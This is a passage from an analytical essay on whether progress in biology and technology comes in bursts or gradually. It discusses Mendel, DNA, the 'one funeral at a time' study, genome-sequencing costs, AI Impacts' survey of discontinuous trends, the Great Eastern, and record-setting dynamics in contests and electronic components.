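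(The dates for acceptance and use are rough, and the choice of a "first large use" is partly a matter of taste.)

*On the Origin of Species* contained several theories, and Mayr thinks it started two separate revolutions. Common descent, the theory that living things branch from shared ancestors, won support very quickly and counts as a burst by any of the three dates. Taxonomists had already arranged species in groups within groups, and Darwin explained why that worked. After 1860, anatomists and fossil hunters devoted much of their research to finding each species' place on the evolutionary tree.

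Natural selection was in the same book, but hardly anyone accepted it for eighty years. Mayr blames its conflict with five prevailing beliefs, including the belief that nature has a purpose. Another problem was that most people thought offspring blend their parents' traits, as when red and white paint make pink. If parents pair at random, blending halves the variation in a population every generation, so less than a thousandth of it remains after ten generations. Selection would soon have almost no differences left to act on.

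Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, had published the solution in 1866. He crossed peas that had round seeds with peas that had wrinkled seeds, and all the offspring had round seeds. When he bred from these, he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio close to three to one. The wrinkled trait had disappeared for a generation and returned undiluted. Mendel inferred that a plant gets one hereditary factor for each trait from each parent and passes on one of the two at random. These factors don't blend, so the variation doesn't disappear.

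Few scientists noticed Mendel's paper until 1900, when Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak reported similar results and drew attention to it. Neglect only partly explains the 34-year delay. By 1900, biologists had watched chromosomes divide and separate under the microscope, so they could guess where Mendel's factors might be. Some historians also doubt that Mendel was looking for a general law of heredity, since he presented his work as a study of plant hybrids. Progress was quick after 1900. By 1913, a student of Thomas Hunt Morgan had mapped the order of several genes on a fruit-fly chromosome. In the late 1930s, Iowa's farmers increased the share of their maize land planted with hybrids from about a tenth to about nine-tenths within four years.

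At first, Mendel's success hurt Darwin's theory. De Vries and other early supporters of Mendel thought that large mutations produced new species and that selection therefore played only a small part. In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that many genes with small effects would produce the smooth variation that Darwin had described. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright then worked out how selection changes the frequency of genes, and Mayr and others combined this work with what naturalists knew about species. Knowledge therefore kept growing during the long delay, because biologists needed several other discoveries before most of them could see that Darwin had been right.

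Research on DNA went faster. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty reported that DNA from a deadly strain of bacteria could make a harmless strain deadly. Enzymes that break down protein didn't stop the effect, but an enzyme that breaks down DNA did. Many biologists still doubted that genes were made of DNA, because proteins have twenty kinds of building block and DNA has only four, which seemed too few for complicated instructions. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that a virus puts mainly DNA into the bacteria it infects. A year later James Watson and Francis Crick, relying partly on Rosalind Franklin's X-ray work, described DNA as two matching strands, which suggested how cells copy genes. By 1966 biologists had worked out which amino acid, if any, each of the 64 three-letter "words" of the genetic code stands for.

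The 22 years from Avery's experiment to the full genetic code look like a burst, but Friedrich Miescher had isolated DNA in 1869, and the first drug from genetically engineered bacteria reached patients only in 1982. Mayr, following the biologist John Maynard Smith, goes further and calls the concepts of molecular biology a smooth continuation of earlier genetics. Biologists kept their idea of the gene and learned what genes are made of. He seems right about the concepts, but his preference for concepts over discoveries is least convincing here, because nobody could read, copy or edit a gene before biologists knew what it was made of. Measured by what it allowed biologists to do, the discovery of DNA's structure was among the largest advances in the field's history.

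### Do new ideas win when their opponents die?

The physicist Max Planck thought new scientific truths were accepted slowly because they do not win over their opponents, who eventually die and are replaced by a generation that grew up with the ideas. People often shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time". If he was right, the pace of science depends partly on how long scientists live.

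Evidence from Darwin's time gives only weak support to the idea that older scientists are slower to accept new theories. In 1978 David Hull and two colleagues examined how British scientists responded to evolution after 1859, and found that age explained less than a tenth of the differences in how quickly they accepted it. But an old scientist could also hold a field back without opposing any theory, because others are reluctant to compete with that scientist.

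Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this possibility in the life sciences. They identified 12,935 elite researchers in the United States by their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. For each of these researchers, they took the papers from the last five years of life that listed the researcher as last author, the usual place for the head of the laboratory. They then found other papers on closely related topics with an algorithm that compares titles, abstracts and subject keywords, but not citations or collaborations. They counted the cluster of papers around each original paper as a subfield, which gave them 3,076 subfields.

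To estimate what would have happened if the star had lived, they used 31,142 subfields around similar papers by stars who were still alive. They matched the papers by journal, year, number of authors, citations and the star's age. They then compared the change in publications after a death with the change over the same period in the matched subfields. Before the deaths, publications in the two groups had followed similar trends.

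| Papers in the subfield | Change after a star's death |
|---|---|
| By the star's past collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, top 1% by citations | +38% |
| All papers | +5.2% (imprecise) |

These changes are relative to the comparison subfields. Activity was already declining in both groups, and it declined less where a star had died. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so even a large drop in their output had little effect on the subfield's total. The gains among non-collaborators grew over time and were concentrated in highly cited work, while their output of little-cited papers barely changed.

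Most of the extra papers came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield. They worked on its main questions but drew on more recent ideas and on literature from outside it. The stars who died had rarely controlled access to the subfield directly, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on the main government funding panels and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had preferred not to challenge a dominant figure. In line with this, non-collaborators' papers rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars and by a statistically insignificant 4% after the deaths of the others.

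*Innovation by Displacement* (2025) overstates the result when it cites the study by Azoulay and colleagues as empirical confirmation of Planck's claim. The economists did not observe opponents rejecting a truth that their successors accepted. The newcomers' papers mostly didn't overturn earlier work, and the economists describe them as many "small r" revolutions. The newcomers also didn't publish more in total, because their papers in the dead star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. The deaths changed the direction of research and perhaps improved it, but there is no sign that they sped up science as a whole. The economists also warn against applying the result to fields such as particle physics, where researchers depend on expensive shared equipment.

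Some researchers renew their own ideas. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) analysed 49 million publications by 3 million scientists from 1900 to 2020. They measured how quickly each person moved into new fields using an exponent β, where the number of fields grows as the number of papers raised to the power β. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had a β of 0.72, so each doubling of his papers brought about 65% more fields, compared with 17% for one specialised physicist with a β of 0.23. Among people with careers of at least forty years, the most wide-ranging quarter were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper late in their careers as the most specialised quarter were early in theirs.

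Disruptive work still became rarer with age in every group, and the result relies on the disruption index, which has known problems with missing references. Wide-ranging researchers may also have been more original from the start. Still, fresh ideas don't seem to depend only on older scientists dying. Lin and colleagues also find that wide-ranging researchers have become rarer in all ten disciplines they examined, which would make fields more dependent on newcomers.

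### What punctuated equilibrium means

People who believe in bursts of progress often borrow the term "punctuated equilibria" from biology. The palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed this pattern of evolution in 1972. They argued that a typical species changes little for millions of years, and that most change happens when a small, isolated population splits off and becomes a new species. Most palaeontologists expected one species to turn gradually into another and blamed gaps in the fossil record when they couldn't find the intermediate forms, but Eldredge and Gould took the record more literally.

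According to New World Encyclopedia's *Ernst Mayr*, Mayr's own account of how new species form provided the theoretical basis for Eldredge and Gould's theory. Eldredge and Gould did not claim that a species appears in one jump. If a new species takes 50,000 years to form and then lasts five million, its formation takes up 1% of its history. The change would look instantaneous in most layers of rock, but an observer at the time would have noticed nothing unusual. Researchers still dispute how common this pattern is. In 2007 Gene Hunt compared about 250 sequences of fossil measurements and found steady change in one direction in only about 5% of them. The rest were split about evenly between stability and drift with no consistent direction.

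Two lessons from punctuated equilibrium carry over to the history of science. Long periods without change need explaining, and a burst on one time scale can be gradual on another. The mechanism carries over less well. Species mostly can't exchange genes once they have separated, while researchers constantly borrow from distant fields, as the outsiders in the Azoulay study did. Researchers can also work toward solving a particular problem, whereas mutations arise regardless of need. Eldredge and Gould did not claim that the bursts come faster over time. Calling the history of science a punctuated equilibrium therefore describes only its pattern of change, which still has to be measured.

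### Bursts from new instruments

The clearest bursts in biology have come from new tools. (Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, even credits a small number of such discoveries with much of the field's progress.) The cost of reading DNA is the best-documented example. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) in the United States has tracked this cost at the sequencing centres it funds since 2001. Its figures, which DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* republishes, fall into three periods:

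| Period | Cost per human genome | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to January 2012 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 5 months |
| January 2012 to May 2022 | $7,700 to $525 | 32 months |

Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, would have brought the 2007 cost down to about $1.6 million by 2012. The actual cost was about 200 times lower. This burst would be visible even on a logarithmic scale. In just over four years, the centres made progress that would have taken about 16 years at the earlier rate.

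The cause was a switch to new sequencing instruments. Older ones read fragments of 500 to 600 DNA letters, relatively few at a time. From January 2008 the centres' figures reflect instruments that read huge numbers of shorter fragments at once. Yet the first quarterly drop, from $7.1 million to about $3 million, equalled only about two years of progress at the earlier rate. Most of the burst came from several years of rapid improvement in the new instruments, much as the superconductor record rose faster once physicists had found a new class of material.

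The fall in sequencing costs didn't surprise the agency that funded the new methods. The National Human Genome Research Institute began funding them in 2004, when a draft of a human-sized genome cost about $10 million. It aimed to reach $100,000 within five years, and the cost in its own data fell below that figure in 2009. A graph of costs alone would leave out the years engineers spent building machines that nobody yet used.

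The NHGRI series also leaves out part of the cost of a genome. It includes labour, chemicals and machines but excludes quality control and most of the analysis. From 2008 the figures assume that researchers already have a reference genome to compare the fragments with, which makes the job easier. Sboner and colleagues (2011) pointed out that a sequencing project also has to pay for collecting samples, managing data and interpreting the results. These costs did not fall nearly as fast, so the cost of learning something useful from a genome fell less than the cost of sequencing it.

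Cheap sequencing also contributed to the jump in protein-prediction scores in 2018 and 2020. Researchers find amino acids that mutate together by comparing a protein with its relatives in other species. This works well only with many related sequences, and public databases had far more of them after 2008. AlphaFold2 also learned from the structures that experimenters had been depositing since the 1970s. The jump therefore depended on two kinds of data that had been growing while the scores were flat. Biologists then adopted the program quickly. DeepMind released the code in 2021 and over 200 million predicted structures in 2022, and most of the leading teams in the 2022 contest built on AlphaFold2.

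CRISPR, a method for editing genes, had a slower start. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino's group in Osaka noticed a pattern of repeated DNA in a gut bacterium but couldn't explain it. Francisco Mojica found similar repeats in very different microbes in the 1990s, and in 2005 he and others realised that the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA. Two years later, researchers at a food company showed that bacteria use this stored DNA to resist viruses that have attacked them before. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues turned one of these defences into a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Within months, two other groups used it to edit human cells, and in 2023 regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for inherited blood disorders.

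CRISPR looks like one of the fastest revolutions in biology if you date it from 2012, but that leaves out the 25 years of obscure microbiology that began in 1987, most of which had nothing to do with editing genes. Biologists could already edit genes before 2012, but they had to design a new protein for each target. With CRISPR they needed only a new short piece of RNA, which is cheap to make, so the sudden change, as with sequencing, was mostly in cost and ease.

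### Better tools, but not more drugs

Faster tools do not seem to have sped up the whole of biomedical research. Drug companies should have been among the first to benefit, but their research became less productive. Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of roughly eightyfold. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law. The decline was remarkably smooth, even though by 2012 chemists could make hundreds of times as many candidate molecules in a year and biologists could read DNA vastly faster.

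The eightyfold fall in new drugs per dollar of research came mostly from rising costs per drug, since annual approvals changed much less than spending did. Scannell and his colleagues give as one reason that each new drug has to compete with every good drug that came before it, including cheap ones whose patents have expired. Regulators have also become more cautious after past disasters. Approvals are an imperfect measure of progress, since a cure for a common disease and a slight improvement on an old pill both count as one. The ratio also stopped falling around 2010 and has risen somewhat since. But sixty years of decline is strong evidence that a burst in one step of research need not produce a burst in the final results. Faster DNA sequencers, for example, do little to shorten the years it takes to test drugs in people.

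Even penicillin's effect is hard to see on a graph of deaths, although its production grew in a burst. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and doctors first treated a patient with penicillin in 1941. In June 1942 the United States had enough of its own penicillin to treat about ten people. By the spring of 1944, its manufacturers had made 2.3 million doses in time for the invasion of Normandy.

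AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for a matching jump in the treatment of syphilis, for which penicillin soon became the standard drug. Its *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) found no discontinuity worth even ten years of progress in US syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015. The largest drop below the trend, worth five years of progress, came around 1940, before penicillin was available, and may have been partly due to a national campaign against syphilis that began in 1938. Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, but the largest yearly change was worth only four years of progress. That last figure is uncertain because the series starts in 1941, which leaves almost no earlier trend for comparison.

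Part of the explanation is that the previous treatment, a year of arsenic and bismuth injections, also worked. Doctors reported cure rates above 90% among patients who completed it, but it was toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients got a full course. Penicillin's great advantage was that it took about eight days and nearly everyone could finish it. Its early success rates ranged from about 60% to 85%, so the share of all patients cured may have risen from under a quarter to well over half, though AI Impacts cautions that the old and new figures may not define a cure in the same way.

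Deaths are also a poor measure for detecting a sudden cure. Before penicillin, about 10% of people with syphilis died of it within forty years, according to Peterman and Kidd's *Trends in Deaths due to Syphilis, United States, 1968—2015*. Even if doctors had prevented every new infection from 1944 onwards, people with organ damage from earlier infections would still have died over the following decades, so the death rate would have declined gradually. AI Impacts' result is therefore good evidence that penicillin did not cause an abrupt fall in deaths, but much weaker evidence that treatment itself improved gradually. The researchers looked only briefly at the effectiveness and cost of treatment, and guess that penicillin wasn't a large jump on either measure, because an arsenic drug introduced in 1910 had already been a huge improvement on mercury, which killed many of the patients who took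 it.

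## Jumps and plateaus in measured performance

AI Impacts' study of penicillin was part of a larger search for sudden jumps in technology. From about 2015 to 2020, the group examined 38 measures of performance, such as building heights, book prices and the energy of particle accelerators, to find a base rate for judging whether AI might improve abruptly. Other researchers have since analysed far bigger collections of records, including millions of entries in programming contests. Performance records are easier to compare than theories, so they allow a more direct test of whether progress comes in jumps, though only for tasks that someone can score.

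### Ten jumps worth more than a century

In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts researchers measure a jump as the number of years of earlier progress it equals, minus the years that actually passed. For example, a gain equal to 100 years of earlier progress that arrives after five years is a 95-year jump. The researchers record jumps of at least ten years and call those of 100 years or more large. They call a jump robust only if the earlier trend was so clear that the new point falls outside any plausible continuation of it, which is a matter of judgement.

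Because the survey subtracts the elapsed time, it records no discontinuity when a technology stands still for a century and then makes up the century's expected progress at once, as AI Impacts acknowledges in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Most people would call that a plateau and a burst, but the survey finds only the jumps that overshoot the old trend.

Ten events produced large, robust jumps:

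| Event | Measure | Years ahead of the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
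| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

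Several of these were less impressive than they look from the numbers alone. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, was inaccurate and fired a small shell. Grace suspects that engineers could have built such a gun earlier but had no reason to. The atomic bomb was a leap in energy per weight, but it's not clear that it was a cheaper explosive than TNT.

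Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) contained at least one large, robust jump. These jumps supplied on average about 14% of a trend's total progress, or 38% in the trends that had any. So even in this collection, most of the progress came in smaller steps. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, though famous, was worth only perhaps 10 to 25 years of progress. The capacity of telecommunication links and the energy of particle accelerators grew without any jumps of ten years.

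### Why the survey gives only an upper bound

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress from friends, readers and strangers online, offered a reward for more, and searched the web for pictures of graphs with abrupt changes. They then looked for data on the suggestions that seemed promising. Because they did not choose trends at random, their sample will contain more jumps than technology in general.

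The effect could be large. Suppose that only 5% of all trends contain a large, robust jump, but that trends with one are nine times as likely as others to end up in the sample. Out of 1,000 trends, 50 would have a jump and 950 wouldn't. The sample would then contain 450 trends with a jump for every 950 without one, so 32% of its trends would have a jump. AI Impacts' figure is therefore compatible with a true share of 5%, or much less. The figure isn't a strict upper limit either, because the researchers covered only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps outside those years.

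Comparisons within the sample are a bit more informative. Sixteen of the trends measured features that are useful but aren't a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. This may be because a single ambitious builder can greatly improve a neglected feature, while one that everybody is trying to improve has fewer easy gains left. Grace raises this as a question and hasn't tested it. If it's right, the measures that scientists care about most should improve more smoothly than the survey's average.

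The dates of the jumps are little evidence for or against acceleration. Most of the jumps happened after 1800, but so did most of the record-keeping. Seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960.

Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with changes in the growth rate. The rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. The airspeed record, for example, rose by 16 mph a year until a British jet beat it by a wide margin in 1956, and by 129 mph a year after that. The intensity of the brightest artificial light grew by about 0.5% a year until the 1940s, and by an average of 90% a year over the next 65 years. If this pattern is general, more fast progress is likely to follow a jump.

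Part of the coincidence follows from the method, however. The researchers start a new trend only at the third point of a faster period, so they measure the first two points against the old, slower rate. Suppose a record that has been rising by one unit a year starts rising by twenty. The first new point equals twenty years of progress at the old rate and counts as a jump of 19 years, although only the speed has changed. Grace herself calls the finding a quick observation that someone should check. There are also clear exceptions. The Egyptians went from the 62.5 metres of Djoser's pyramid to 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years.

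### The *Great Eastern*

The *Great Eastern* illustrates how much the size of a jump depends on the trend before it. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed this iron steamship to carry passengers to the Far East. It was 211 metres long and had about six times the volume of any other ship at the time.

Nobody has assembled a long record of the world's largest ships, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) uses the Royal Navy's largest ships instead. This is a reasonable substitute, because three years before the *Great Eastern*, the world's biggest ship was only slightly larger than the Navy's biggest. The measure is an old English estimate of cargo capacity, calculated from a ship's length and width. By this measure, the *Great Eastern* was 22,990 tons, while HMS *Duke of Wellington*, which the Navy completed in 1852, was 3,759.

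AI Impacts puts the jump at 416 years ahead of an exponential trend, which implies that the Navy's ships had been growing by a little over 0.4% a year. But from 1804 to 1852 they grew from 2,530 tons to 3,759, or about 0.8% a year. At that rate, the jump would be about half as many years. AI Impacts also found that a hyperbolic curve fits the whole series better. One divided by the cube of the tonnage falls over time in a roughly straight line that reaches zero in about 1869, when the tonnage would be infinite. A ship launched in 1858 could therefore be no more than about 11 years ahead of this trend, however large it was.

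| Assumed earlier trend | Years the *Great Eastern* was ahead |
|---|---|
| Constant yearly gain, as in 1804–1852 | about 750 |
| Constant percentage growth, AI Impacts' estimate | 416 |
| Constant percentage growth, as in 1804–1852 | about 210 |
| Hyperbolic growth | 11 |

(AI Impacts calculated the 416 and the 11. The other two figures apply its formula to its tonnages for 1804 and 1852. If one measures size by the weight of water a ship displaces, the exponential trend gives 407 years and the hyperbolic one 13.)

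No ship of any size could have scored more than 11 years in the last row, so the score there doesn't show that the *Great Eastern* was unremarkable. The hyperbola also failed as a forecast almost at once, because shipbuilders did not exceed the ship's length and tonnage for more than forty years, or its passenger capacity until 1913. But the hyperbola does show that a slow exponential trend had already stopped describing the Navy's ships by the 1850s, when engineers were replacing wood with iron. The Navy's longest wooden frigates strained so badly that their seams opened, and its first iron-hulled warship, HMS *Warrior*, was a jump of 77 years in 1860 if one assumes exponential growth.

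In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere measured the *Great Eastern*'s lead without extrapolating a trend. He counted 41 years until another passenger ship exceeded its length. For journeys around the world, the size of the jump again depends on the trend chosen. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 cut the record by 31 hours, which was one year ahead of a linear trend but 27.5 years ahead of a trend in which the time halves at regular intervals.

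The ship was also a commercial failure. Its owners never filled the holds, and its first American venture took in $120,000 when they had expected $700,000. Its main success was laying the second transatlantic telegraph cable. One engineer had shown that a very large iron ship was possible. In frontier records, that progress dates from the launch, though most shipowners had no use for a ship that size until the end of the century.

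### Records in nearly seven million attempts

A different way to study jumps is to look at every attempt, including the failures, and ask when records fall. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, did this for more than 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine datasets:

| Dataset | Tasks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 |
| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 |
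| AI benchmarks | 385 | 10,439 |
| Contests in computational biomedicine | 70 | 15,529 |
| Data-science contests on Kaggle | 2,067 | 5,792,702 |
| Data-science contests on TopCoder | 414 | 188,807 |
| Programming contests on very hard problems | 19 | 45,914 |
| Formula 1 racing | 41 | 589,081 |
| Wheel-building experiments | 56 | 1,400 |

Each task has a numerical score, such as the temperature at which a material superconducts or a car's speed on a particular circuit. Yin and Wang report three regularities that hold in all nine datasets. This consistency matters because Kaggle supplies 85% of the attempts and the four scientific datasets at the top of the table only 3%.

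Waiting times between records are heavy-tailed, meaning very long waits are much more common than they would be if every attempt had the same chance of success. If each attempt had a 1% chance of setting a record, the average wait would be 100 attempts, and only about four waits in 100,000 would be longer than 1,000 attempts. Such extreme waits are far more common in the datasets. Most attempts fall within a few long plateaus, and the records cluster between them.

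In all nine datasets, the number of records also grows more slowly than the number of attempts, but faster than it would under blind search, where each attempt is an independent random draw from a fixed range of possible scores. The n-th blind attempt has a 1 in n chance of being the best so far. Adding up these chances gives the number of records to expect on average, which is roughly the natural logarithm of n (ln n), or about 7 records after a thousand attempts and 14 after a million. At the other extreme, some models of cultural evolution assume that people copy the best solution and have a constant chance of improving it, so that records grow in proportion to n.

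Finally, the more attempts people have made at a task since its last record, the more they will probably need before the next one. This makes it hard to predict the total number of records a task will see. Yin and Wang find that the typical deviation from the average total grows roughly in proportion to the average, so some tasks end up with several times as many records as others in the same field. If records were independent events with an average total of 100 per task, most tasks would end up within 10 or so of the average.

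Differences in difficulty between tasks could explain part of this last pattern. If each task had its own constant chance of a record, hard tasks would tend to have long waits both before and after any given moment, and easy tasks short ones. Pooling the tasks would then produce a correlation between past and future waits, and widely scattered totals, even if past events on a task had no influence on later ones. Yin and Wang prefer to explain all three regularities by how people search.

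### A model with radical and incremental steps

In Yin and Wang's model, a solution has a very large number of components, each with a score between 0 and 1, and its performance is a weighted sum of these scores. Each new attempt is either radical or incremental. In a radical attempt, every component gets a new random score, regardless of earlier work. In an incremental attempt, one component of the best solution so far gets a new random score and the rest stay the same. If the new score is higher than the old one, the attempt sets a record and the next incremental attempt changes a different component. Otherwise, the next incremental attempt changes the same component again. The model's only adjustable number is the share of attempts that are radical.

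The growth in records follows from how long a single component takes to improve. Suppose its current score is x. A new draw beats it with probability 1 − x and fails with probability x, so the chance of w failures in a row is x multiplied by itself w times. Since x could be anything between 0 and 1 at the outset, we have to average over all its possible values. The result is simple:

chance of at least w failures in a row = 1/(w + 1)

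So the first draw has a 1 in 2 chance of failing, and the first ten have a 1 in 11 chance of all failing. If each draw instead had a fixed 1 in 2 chance of failing, ten failures in a row would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance. The long waits come from the components that happened to start with a high score.

The average wait is the sum of these chances, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. This sum has no upper limit, but no wait can be longer than n in a history of n attempts, so the sum stops at 1/n and is about ln n. If a record takes about ln n attempts on average, n attempts produce about n/ln n records. When the number of attempts rises from a thousand to a million, ln n doubles, so the number of records rises about 500-fold. With a constant chance of success, it would rise a thousandfold.

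Radical attempts add few records. The model treats the differences between radical solutions as larger than all the small refinements put together, so a radical attempt has to beat the earlier radical ones, as in blind search. If a share p of the attempts are incremental, the expected number of records is roughly

p × n/ln n + (1 − p) × ln n

If a tenth of 10,000 attempts are incremental, this formula gives about 109 incremental records and 8 radical ones. As n grows, the incremental term dominates for any p above zero. Yin and Wang therefore argue that fields with very different mixtures of bold and cautious work should follow the same curve.

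The model also explains why stalls last. If Q draws on a component have already failed, the chance of at least w more failures is about Q/(Q + w). A search that has stalled for 10 attempts therefore has about an even chance of stalling for at least 10 more, and one that has stalled for 1,000 has about an even chance of stalling for at least 1,000 more. This is because the failures are evidence that the component's current version is already good, even though the component itself hasn't changed during the stall.

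The model explains three separate patterns with one mechanism, but it assumes an infinite supply of fresh components. A real design has a limited number of parts, and once engineers have improved all of them, they have to return to parts that are already good, where further gains take longer. The n/ln n curve should therefore hold only while a field still has plenty of parts that nobody has worked on. Holton's account of new branches in physics similarly assumed that there would always be another branch to explore.

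The model also describes how many records are set, not how large they are. Nearly all the records in the example above are refinements, but the eight radical ones could account for most of the total gain. A field could closely match Yin and Wang's curve whether its few largest jumps made up a tenth of its progress or nine-tenths.

### What happens when people can see the best solution

If most records come from refining the best solution, they should come faster when everyone can see that solution. Yin and Wang tested this using 19 programming contests in which contestants competed to find better approximate answers to problems with no known fast exact method. In the earlier contests, entries were public from the start. In later ones, the organisers kept entries secret for the first two days and then published them. Over equal intervals, the open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records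 as the secret ones.

Other changes between the earlier and later contests could have affected the comparison across them. Within the later contests, contestants set records faster after the second day, when one would normally expect records to become harder to set. That is better evidence for the effect of openness, though some of the increase was probably a one-off, as contestants combined ideas that had built up during the secret phase. It's also easy to copy a leading entry and improve it slightly, so a 2.3-fold increase in records may correspond to a much smaller increase in performance.

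A second test used data-science contests in which people couldn't see each other's solutions. In the model, the current record holder can refine the best solution, while everyone else has to beat it without seeing it. As the number of attempts rises from 100 to 10,000, the record holder's chance of setting a new record on each attempt should fall by half, and everyone else's by a factor of 100. The results were close to this: record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while the rate for other contestants fell almost in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. But record holders are probably also the most skilled contestants, which would give them an advantage even if everyone could see the best solution. Yin and Wang suggest that a similar advantage may matter in drug discovery, chip manufacturing and AI.

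### Electronic components, year by year

Yin and Wang count attempts rather than years, and they don't measure the size of each improvement. A 2005 study of 14 commercial technologies from four markets, by Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, fills some of this gap. They found that performance followed paths that looked like irregular steps, with little improvement between jumps. Business textbooks often draw an S-shaped curve instead, with progress that starts slowly, speeds up, and then slows again.

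*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012) compared a model called Step And Wait with eight others on 25 technologies in six markets. Moore's law did not hold in general, and there was no market in which it held for every technology. Sood and colleagues also found that technologies with long average waits between steps continued to make large steps. So a long plateau doesn't have to mean slow progress overall, since the eventual step may make up for it. Newer technologies improved faster than older ones, which is slight evidence for acceleration, though it comes from a few markets that the researchers selected.

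The most detailed product data come from M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*. They combined the catalogues of two electronic component distributors, DigiKey and Mouser, into 1,739,040 product records and tracked 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. To limit the influence of outliers, they defined each year's frontier as the level that only the best 1% of that year's products exceeded. A year counted as an advance if its frontier exceeded the previous best by more than about 26%. Consecutive years of advance formed one episode.

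Of the 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single observed year. The share stayed between 72% and 83% when M'Hamdi and Jeong varied the threshold from 12% to a doubling. They also found that, in 73 three-year periods that began with an advance, the first gain made up on average 79.3% of the total improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale. Under steady exponential growth, the first year would have accounted for a third.

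We should expect brief episodes of any rare event, so these figures are weaker support for bursts than they sound. M'Hamdi and Jeong recorded an advance in 11% of the yearly observations in a wider set of 204 capabilities. If every year had an independent 11% chance of an advance, 89% of episodes would last a single year. The comparison is rough because the 29 capabilities may have a somewhat different rate, but it suggests that large advances are, if anything, slightly more clustered than chance would produce. The 79.3% is also unsurprising, because every three-year period starts with a large gain by definition and two ordinary years usually follow. M'Hamdi and Jeong themselves write that showing a real mechanism of punctuated change would require comparisons with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

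Gaps in the data can also make progress look more sudden. If a capability has too few products in some years, several years of improvement appear as a single gain. The catalogues show what companies sell, so gradual improvements to a chip in the laboratory would appear as a jump when a new generation went on sale. Progress in some capabilities was much smoother than average. Memory clock speeds rose fairly gradually, while the maximum output current of one type of voltage regulator hardly rose at all.

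M'Hamdi and Jeong did find evidence that advances are hard to predict. They built a forecasting model from four facts about a capability's history, including its recent growth and the time since its last advance. When they added twenty facts about the products on sale, such as how many there were and how many companies made them, the forecasts got worse. The main score, which was the chance that the model would rank a year with an advance above a year without one, fell by about four percentage points.

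They also tested whether an advance became less likely as more years passed since the last one, as Yin and Wang's third regularity would suggest. They found a slight decline, but after they allowed for slow changes in the general pace, it was no larger than chance would produce. With only 109 complete intervals between advances, they might well have missed a real effect. Still, the claim that stalls predict further stalls has much better support when time is counted in attempts rather than years.

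### From performance records to science

A graph of records always moves in steps, and blind search alone produces long plateaus. After 1,000 random draws, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will contain no record. Anyone who takes a long plateau as evidence of a crisis, or the next record as evidence of a revolution, needs to show that blind search would not have produced the same pattern. Yin and Wang's second and third regularities do this better than their first, because blind search produces too few records and no link between past and future waits.

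Counting in attempts also leaves open whether progress is speeding up over time. If a field relies on blind search, its records grow as ln n. With the same number of attempts every year, new records become rarer. But if the total number of attempts grows by 5% a year, ln n rises by about 0.05 a year, and the field sets a record about every twenty years indefinitely. If records grow as n/ln n instead, the same 5% growth in attempts makes the yearly number of records grow by nearly 5% a year. The same kind of search can look like a slowdown, steady progress or acceleration, depending on how fast research input grows.

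The last difficulty is that a score has to stay the same for a task's whole history. Kaggle's organisers decide in advance what counts as a better solution, and superconductor researchers have agreed since 1911 that a higher critical temperature is an advance. But major theoretical changes often alter which questions people ask, and a fixed score can't measure that. Copernicus's theory, for example, would not have shown up on a chart of the best planetary predictions.

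## How separate jumps can add up to a smooth curve

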